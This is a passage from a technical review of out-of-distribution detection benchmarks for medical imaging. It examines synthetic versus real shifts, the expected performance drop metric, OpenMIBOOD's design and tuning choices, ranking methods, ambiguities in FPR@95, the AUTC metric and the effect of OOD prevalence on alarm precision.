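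A score above that limit suggests the altered scans differed in some other way. For example, the software may have resampled them after the shuffling, which would blend neighbouring points and create new brightness values. The detector would then have picked up the resampling rather than the defect. Synthetic tests can therefore contain the kind of shortcut they are meant to avoid.

The Mahalanobis distance makes such traces more important, because even a tiny rounding difference can stand out in directions where the training histograms hardly vary. The 150 shares in each histogram always add up to the same total, so their covariance matrix has no exact inverse. The distance requires one, so the score may depend on how the software handles this. The covariance estimate would be unstable anyway in the MRI tests, which have only about 160 training scans. Frolova and colleagues acknowledge that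 the method needs more than 150 scans.

The same group later reported much weaker results. A revised version compresses the histograms first, which removes most of the directions with little variation. Its AUROC for chest CT from other scanners was 0.73, compared with 0.994 in the original paper. The compression may explain the drop, but the researchers also changed other parts of the experiment.

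The histogram detector's second place in MOOD is harder to dismiss, because the organisers ran the test on secret scans. The result suggests that many of the sample-level anomalies changed a scan's overall brightness or left traces in its histogram, and that an entrant could rank highly without finding small lesions. Without the official scores, we can't tell how close the detector came to the winner or how far ahead of the rest it was.

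### From synthetic changes to real shifts

The same group ran a more careful comparison in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023). They again used chest CT and brain MRI, but tested each synthetic change separately. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of ID scans, then measured the share of OOD scans it missed. A detector that guessed at random would miss 95%.

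The next table compares three detectors. The first is an updated version of the group's synthetic-anomaly detector, and the second measures the distance to the most similar training histogram. The third summarises a segmentation network's features with singular value decomposition (SVD), then measures the distance to the nearest training scan.

| OOD scans (share missed) | Synthetic-anomaly training | Histogram | Network features |
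|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, local noise, blur or contrast change | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Chest CT, elastic deformation | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Chest CT, other scanners | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Chest CT, COVID-19 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Head CT | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Abdominal CT | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Brain MRI, local noise, blur or contrast change | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Brain MRI, simulated motion | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
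| Brain MRI, simulated faults in the raw data | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Brain MRI, other scanners | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training on synthetic anomalies worked best for detecting local noise, blur and contrast changes, which closely resemble the defects used in training. On chest CT, it missed 11% of scans with these changes but 73% of scans from other scanners, so the synthetic test alone would have greatly overstated how well the method detects scans from other scanners.

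This test also affects the overall ranking. Across all six CT tests, synthetic-anomaly training missed the fewest scans on average, 36% compared with 42% for network features and 43% for the histogram. Across just the four tests with real scans, network features missed the fewest, 44% compared with 48% for each of the other two methods.

Vasiliuk and colleagues write that no medical imaging process produces this kind of local noise, so a good score on it has "no clinical value". They accept some synthetic tests, however. Patient motion and faults in the raw data spoil real MRI scans, and simulating these problems can show whether a detector would detect them. The detector trained on synthetic anomalies did badly on both, probably because they affect the whole image and it was trained to find local defects.

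The researchers also varied the severity of each change from barely noticeable to heavily distorted. Most detectors improved steadily as the distortion grew. The synthetic-anomaly detector's performance depended more on the type of change than on its severity. It found local noise and elastic deformation at almost every level, but missed motion and raw-data faults even when they were severe. A benchmark with only one type of defect could therefore make this detector look very good or very poor, depending on the defect chosen.

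Real shifts can also be trivial to detect. One detector used only the total volume that a segmentation network marked as tumour. It missed 1% of MRI scans with a different type of brain tumour and none of the scans from healthy people. Vasiliuk and colleagues recommend running such simple detectors on any new benchmark, real or synthetic. A complex detector's high score means little if brightness or volume alone is enough to detect the shift.

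### Weighing a shift by the harm it does

So far, every missed OOD scan has counted the same, but a faint blur may not affect the segmentation network at all. In *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023), the group proposed counting each missed scan by how much worse the network performs on it. Their metric is the expected performance drop (EPD):

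$$\text{EPD} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\Big[\big(S_0 - S(x,y)\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ accepted}]\Big].$$

Here $S(x,y)$ measures how well the network's outline of the target matches the correct outline $y$, and $S_0$ is its average on ID scans. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the detector accepts the scan and 0 if it flags it. The threshold again accepts 95% of ID scans. Lower values of the metric are better.

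Suppose the network normally scores 0.9, and scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on four OOD scans. Without a detector, the EPD is $(0+0+0.4+0.8)/4 = 0.3$. A detector that flags the first two scans leaves the EPD at 0.3, while one that flags the last two, where the network does worse, lowers it to 0, even though both detectors catch half of the OOD scans.

Synthetic corruptions suit this approach because adding noise to a scan doesn't move the tumour, so researchers can still use the original outline to measure how much the segmentation worsens. Vasiliuk and colleagues found AUROCs of only 0.5 to 0.6 for the mildest corruptions, but the EPD was close to zero because the segmentation network still performed well on these scans.

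The new metric also changed the ranking of detectors. The table gives averages over five CT shifts, four of them real.

| Detector | AUROC | EPD |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-anomaly training | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Network features | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Histogram | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Entropy | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| No detector | – | 0.38 |

Synthetic-anomaly training has the second-lowest AUROC but the best EPD, though its lead over the next two detectors is tiny. The rankings probably differ because AUROC covers every threshold, while EPD uses only one. On head CT, the detector flagged most scans correctly but seems to have given the few it missed lower anomaly scores than nearly all the chest scans. This lowers AUROC, but how far the missed scans fall below the threshold doesn't affect EPD.

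EPD also shows when a better segmentation network would help more than a detector. A network trained on scans with added noise, missing slices and other changes marked fewer false lesions on the CT shifts without a detector than the original network did with any detector.

EPD has a serious weakness, because flagging a harmless OOD scan usually doesn't worsen the score. In the example with four scans, a detector that flags all of them also gets an EPD of 0, even though the network would have handled two of them well. This happened with brain MRI from other scanners. Without a detector, the EPD was only 0.03, so the network worked almost as well as usual. The histogram detector lowered it to 0.00, but in the group's earlier comparison it did so by flagging every scan from those scanners. A hospital with such a scanner would lose the use of the network for a very small gain.

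EPD also measures harm to the network's performance on its task, not harm to the patient. If a network correctly outlines a tumour of the hearing nerve on a scan that also shows an aneurysm, EPD would treat the scan as harmless. It therefore can't replace a benchmark like MOOD, which has no segmentation task and tests whether a detector can find the aneurysm.

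## How do choices in the benchmark's design decide the winner?

The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector ranks first in OpenMIBOOD under every way of averaging tried below, but the ranking of the other detectors depends heavily on the benchmark's design. ViM, for example, ranks second on average, fourth in the histology benchmark, and 19th of 24 on the two sets of tumour images from the same laboratory as the ID images. Tuning, the choice of network and the definition of the metric also affect the results. In a hospital where OOD images are rare, most alarms from even the best detector would be false.

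### Tuning on OOD images

Gutbrod and colleagues split each OOD dataset into validation and test images. For each benchmark, they pooled the validation images from the near-OOD datasets and used that pool to choose the detectors' settings. The tuning and test images are different, but they come from the same datasets. For one tumour type, they tuned on four slides and tested on 41 others from the same source.

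Some detectors gain more than others when the OOD validation and test images come from the same source. MSP has no settings to tune, while the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector learns its layer weights from OOD validation images. If the scanner used for the OOD slides adds a slight colour cast, the weights can favour the layers that respond to it, which helps the detector on the test slides because they have the same cast.

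Without this detector, ViM moves up to first place on near-OOD images and feature-based detectors still lead, but the best mean FPR@95 rises from 12% to 49%.

Gutbrod and colleagues call the multi-layer detector's results "potentially misleading" because they are concerned that it mainly detects covariate shift, not because of the tuning. Tuning probably doesn't fully explain its lead, since the detector also scored 1.000 on the far-OOD cell samples, which were not in the tuning pool.

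A stricter benchmark would tune on some OOD datasets and test on others, as Cao and colleagues did with their unrelated images. Using the original settings would also bias the comparison, because developers tuned most detectors on everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* therefore repeats the search for settings on each benchmark.

### When the disease and the hospital change together

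If the scans of an unfamiliar disease also come from an unfamiliar hospital, a high AUROC may only mean that the detector recognises the scanner. In a brain test by Islam and colleagues, the ID scans show healthy brains from one collection and the OOD scans show tumours from another. A detector could get a perfect score by telling the two collections apart, without responding to any tumour.

Islam and colleagues' chest X-ray test controls better for image source. The ID images show normal chests or pneumonia and come from a collection that the Radiological Society of North America drew from the US National Institutes of Health archive. The near-OOD images come from the same archive but show other findings. The researchers removed duplicates so that no image could be both ID and OOD.

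Researchers can also withhold a diagnosis from a single collection, as Berger and colleagues did, or insert artificial defects into normal scans, as the MOOD organisers did. If scans of the unfamiliar disease come only from another hospital, researchers can add healthy scans from that hospital as a control group. The AUROC for separating that hospital's diseased scans from its healthy ones would then measure the effect of the disease more directly.

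OpenMIBOOD's histology benchmark allows a similar check, because only the tumour type is new in domains 5 and 7. The table compares the ranking on all seven near-OOD domains with the ranking on these two, using the AUROCs that Gutbrod and colleagues published for each domain. The detector fDBD measures how far an image's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries, and DICE keeps only the most important weights of the last layer.

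| Detector | All seven domains: AUROC (place) | Domains 5 and 7: AUROC (place) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 0.918 (1) | 0.726 (1) |
| Residual score | 0.658 (2) | 0.597 (2) |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.632 (3) | 0.581 (6) |
| ViM | 0.627 (4) | 0.563 (19) |
| fDBD | 0.583 (10) | 0.589 (3) |
| ReAct | 0.574 (11) | 0.588 (4) |
| DICE | 0.542 (20) | 0.583 (5) |

DICE has the lowest average across all of OpenMIBOOD but ranks fifth here. That rank doesn't make it a good detector of new tumours, because the detectors in places 2 to 19 are within 0.034 of each other, and with only 251 ID crops, each AUROC on one domain has a standard error of about 0.02. Once the source is fixed, the benchmark can hardly distinguish most of the detectors.

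OOD test sets can also contain images that belong in the ID group, such as a photograph of an object from a trained class. The benchmark then counts an error when the detector accepts the image. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that cleaning 11 OOD sets of everyday photographs lowered the average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. The change ranged from 0.7 to 25.1 percentage points, so contamination can distort comparisons between datasets.

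*Fi-ImageNet-1k* found that, on its own OOD photographs, a Mahalanobis-family detector was the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. Detectors that reshape activations or weights did worst. This is nearly the opposite of the ImageNet near-OOD ranking that Gutbrod and colleagues used for comparison, where SCALE came first. The studies differ in their networks, Mahalanobis variants and test images, so the reversal may have several causes.

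### Mean scores and mean ranks

OpenMIBOOD ranks detectors by their mean AUROC over three benchmarks. It could instead rank them within each benchmark and average the ranks. The next table applies both methods to the near-OOD results of Gutbrod and colleagues, with each detector's place among the 24 in brackets.

| Detector | Histology | Surgery | Brain MRI | Mean AUROC | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
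| ViM | 0.627 (4) | 0.811 (2) | 0.984 (2) | 0.807 (2) | 2.7 (2) |
| Residual score | 0.658 (2) | 0.770 (3) | 0.967 (4) | 0.798 (3) | 3.0 (3) |
| SCALE | 0.557 (18) | 0.390 (23) | 0.843 (7) | 0.597 (10) | 16.0 (18) |
| ReAct | 0.574 (11) | 0.484 (17) | 0.702 (12) | 0.587 (11) | 13.3 (tied 10) |
| ODIN | 0.614 (7) | 0.418 (19) | 0.595 (14) | 0.542 (15) | 13.3 (tied 10) |

ReAct beats SCALE on two of the three benchmarks but has a lower mean AUROC. Brain MRI has much more influence on the mean because its scores vary widely. Without the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, near-OOD AUROCs range from 0.26 to 0.98 on brain MRI but only from 0.52 to 0.66 on histology. SCALE's good result on brain scans therefore outweighs its poor results elsewhere. The top six detectors are the same under both methods, so the choice between them mainly affects the middle of the table.

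Mean rank treats a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1, and it depends on which other detectors are in the comparison. For example, ReAct and ODIN tie at a mean rank of 13.3. Removing RankFeat, another hybrid detector, puts ODIN ahead, while removing NNGuide instead puts ReAct ahead.

A statistical test can help show which differences in rank are meaningful. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses the Friedman test, which checks whether detectors' average ranks over many comparisons differ more than they would by chance. Three benchmarks are too few for the test to work well. If two detectors were equally good, one or the other would still win all three a quarter of the time.

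### One network, one seed

OpenMIBOOD trained each of its three classifiers once, with random seed 0, and drew its test splits at random. The surgical in-distribution test set is one operation out of six, and the histology one is five slides out of 50. The published AUROCs don't show how much the detectors' ranking would change with another seed or another draw.

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* reuses the official networks, which makes its results easier to compare with the original ones. But if the surgical classifier's tendency to predict "grasper" is partly an accident of one training run, every study that reuses the network will have the same problem.

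In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski compared three variants of the same kind of network, using ResNet-101 and ResNet-110. Even these small changes in architecture made the OOD metrics unstable. Larger changes can produce a different winner. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* concludes that the features a network learns largely determine which detector works. Under stronger shifts, NNGuide and fDBD were among the leaders on convolutional networks, but other detectors led on a vision transformer. These experiments used everyday photographs.

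In histology tests by Oh and colleagues, pretraining mattered more than the choice of detector. Wong and colleagues trained each of their fetal ultrasound networks five times, which is a better basis for comparing detectors than a single run.

### Errors and variants in the code

Benchmarks can test different methods under the same detector name. ASH has three versions, which prune small feature values the same way but treat the remaining ones differently. Gutbrod and colleagues tested the version that replaces the remaining values with a positive constant. They describe ReAct as setting large feature values to zero, whereas the original method caps them. If their code follows that description, they tested a different detector from the original ReAct.

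In October 2025, Gutbrod and colleagues updated OpenMIBOOD's results for ViM and for NNGuide, a method that adjusts the energy score by an image's similarity to training images. The mean near-OOD AUROCs given here, 0.807 for ViM and 0.516 for NNGuide, match the June 2025 conference version, so the updated figures may differ. ViM leads the residual score by only 0.009, so a small correction could move it out of second place.

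ViM's June result on surgical frames with medium smoke looks odd. Its AUROC is 0.636, although the two scores ViM adds together, the residual and energy, have AUROCs of only 0.391 and 0.237 in the results of Gutbrod and colleagues. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the smoky frames have the lower average on both, so the sum should also have an AUROC below 0.5.

The cause may be harmless, since the two detectors may have used different numbers of principal directions after tuning, in which case ViM did not contain the same residual. Skewed scores or a mistake in the code could also produce the result. Readers can make this kind of check on any results table that lists a hybrid detector and its parts, because their scores should be consistent.

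### Two meanings of FPR@95

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed evaluation methods in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and found that papers disagree about whether ID or OOD images are the "positive" class. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes what FPR@95 measures. If OOD images are positive, FPR@95 is the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. If ID images are positive, it is the share of OOD images missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

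A detector's FPR@95 can differ widely depending on whether the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images or to accept 95% of ID images. Suppose both sets of scores are Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for ID images and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for OOD images. Catching 95% of OOD images requires a threshold of −0.29, which flags 61% of ID images. Accepting 95% of ID images requires a threshold of 1.64, which misses 25% of OOD images. A paper could report either 61% or 25% as this detector's FPR@95.

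OpenMIBOOD's text is ambiguous about which error rate it reports, because Gutbrod and colleagues call out-of-distribution (OOD) images positive but describe a threshold set on in-distribution (ID) images. Their histology values are consistent only with treating OOD images as positive, so the code, which extends OpenOOD's, seems to report the share of ID images flagged as OOD.

| Study | Threshold | Reported share |
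|---|---|---|
| OpenMIBOOD, judging by its values | Catches 95% of OOD images | ID images flagged |
| Islam and colleagues | Catches 95% of OOD images | ID images flagged |
| MOOD 2020 | Catches 95% of abnormal scans | Normal scans flagged |
| Vasiliuk and colleagues, 3D segmentation | Accepts 95% of ID scans | OOD scans missed |
| Pacheco and colleagues, skin lesions | Accepts 95% of ID images | OOD images caught |

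### One threshold for every kind of image

When OOD images are positive, FPR@95 also allows a different threshold for every OOD dataset, but a hospital has to choose one threshold before it knows what images it will receive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on ID images, or on a separate OOD validation set, and using it for every test set.

They show the difference with two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, both trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. SNGP combines an approximate Gaussian process with features that preserve distances between images. In the table, each detector uses a single threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

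| OOD images | ODIN: AUROC / missed / AUTC | SNGP: AUROC / missed / AUTC |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, varied objects | 0.991 / 4% / 0.336 | 0.974 / 14% / 0.264 |
| LSUN, scenes | 0.979 / 11% / 0.352 | 0.991 / 5% / 0.161 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.899 / 51% / 0.404 | 0.991 / 5% / 0.183 |

ODIN's threshold works well for Tiny ImageNet but misses half of the house numbers.

AUTC, the area under the threshold curve, is the researchers' own metric. They plot the share of ID images flagged and the share of OOD images missed against the threshold, then average the areas under the two curves. Lower values are better. A perfect detector with complete separation gets 0 and a random one gets 0.5. The metric is meant to reward a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, which makes the exact threshold less critical.

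For scores between 0 and 1, the formula simplifies. The area under the first curve is the mean ID score, $\bar{s}_{\text{ID}}$, and the area under the second is one minus the mean OOD score, $\bar{s}_{\text{OOD}}$, so

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \bar{s}_{\text{ID}} - \bar{s}_{\text{OOD}}}{2}.$$

AUTC measures only the distance between the average ID score and the average OOD score. If ID images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and OOD images score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the averages are 0.3 and 0.625 and AUTC is 0.338. Squaring every score keeps the images in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.875, but AUTC rises to 0.349.

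Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to rescaling. This is a serious drawback for comparing detectors on medical images, because Mahalanobis distances and energies don't naturally lie between 0 and 1, so the result depends on how researchers convert them. A better AUTC also doesn't always mean fewer errors. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN but misses more than three times as many OOD images at the chosen threshold. The researchers also note that AUTC weights false alarms and missed images equally, so they recommend reporting the two areas separately, alongside the error rates at a fixed threshold.

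### When OOD images are rare

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common OOD images are, but AUROC and FPR@95 do not. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 images, of which 100 (1%) are OOD. Its detector catches 95% of the OOD images and flags 12% of the ID images, about the mean near-OOD FPR@95 of OpenMIBOOD's top detector. It raises 95 true alarms and $0.12 \times 9{,}900 = 1{,}188$ false ones, so about 7% of its alarms are correct.

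| ID images flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, the mean near-OOD rate for ViM | 95 | 4,851 | 2% |
| 12%, the mean near-OOD rate for multi-layer Mahalanobis | 95 | 1,188 | 7% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |

OpenMIBOOD has the opposite mix. Gutbrod and colleagues report that the average covariate-shifted or OOD test set is about 24 times as large as the ID test set in histology and 59 times as large in surgery. With 9,600 OOD images and 400 ID images, the detector that flags 12% of ID images would raise 9,120 true alarms and 48 false ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be correct.

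A test set made up mostly of OOD images also inflates average precision when OOD images are the positive class. In OpenMIBOOD's test on histology domain 3, about 98% of the images were OOD. Gutbrod and colleagues ran this test on KLM, a detector that compares an image's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. KLM had an AUROC of 0.475, slightly worse than chance, but an average precision of 0.985.
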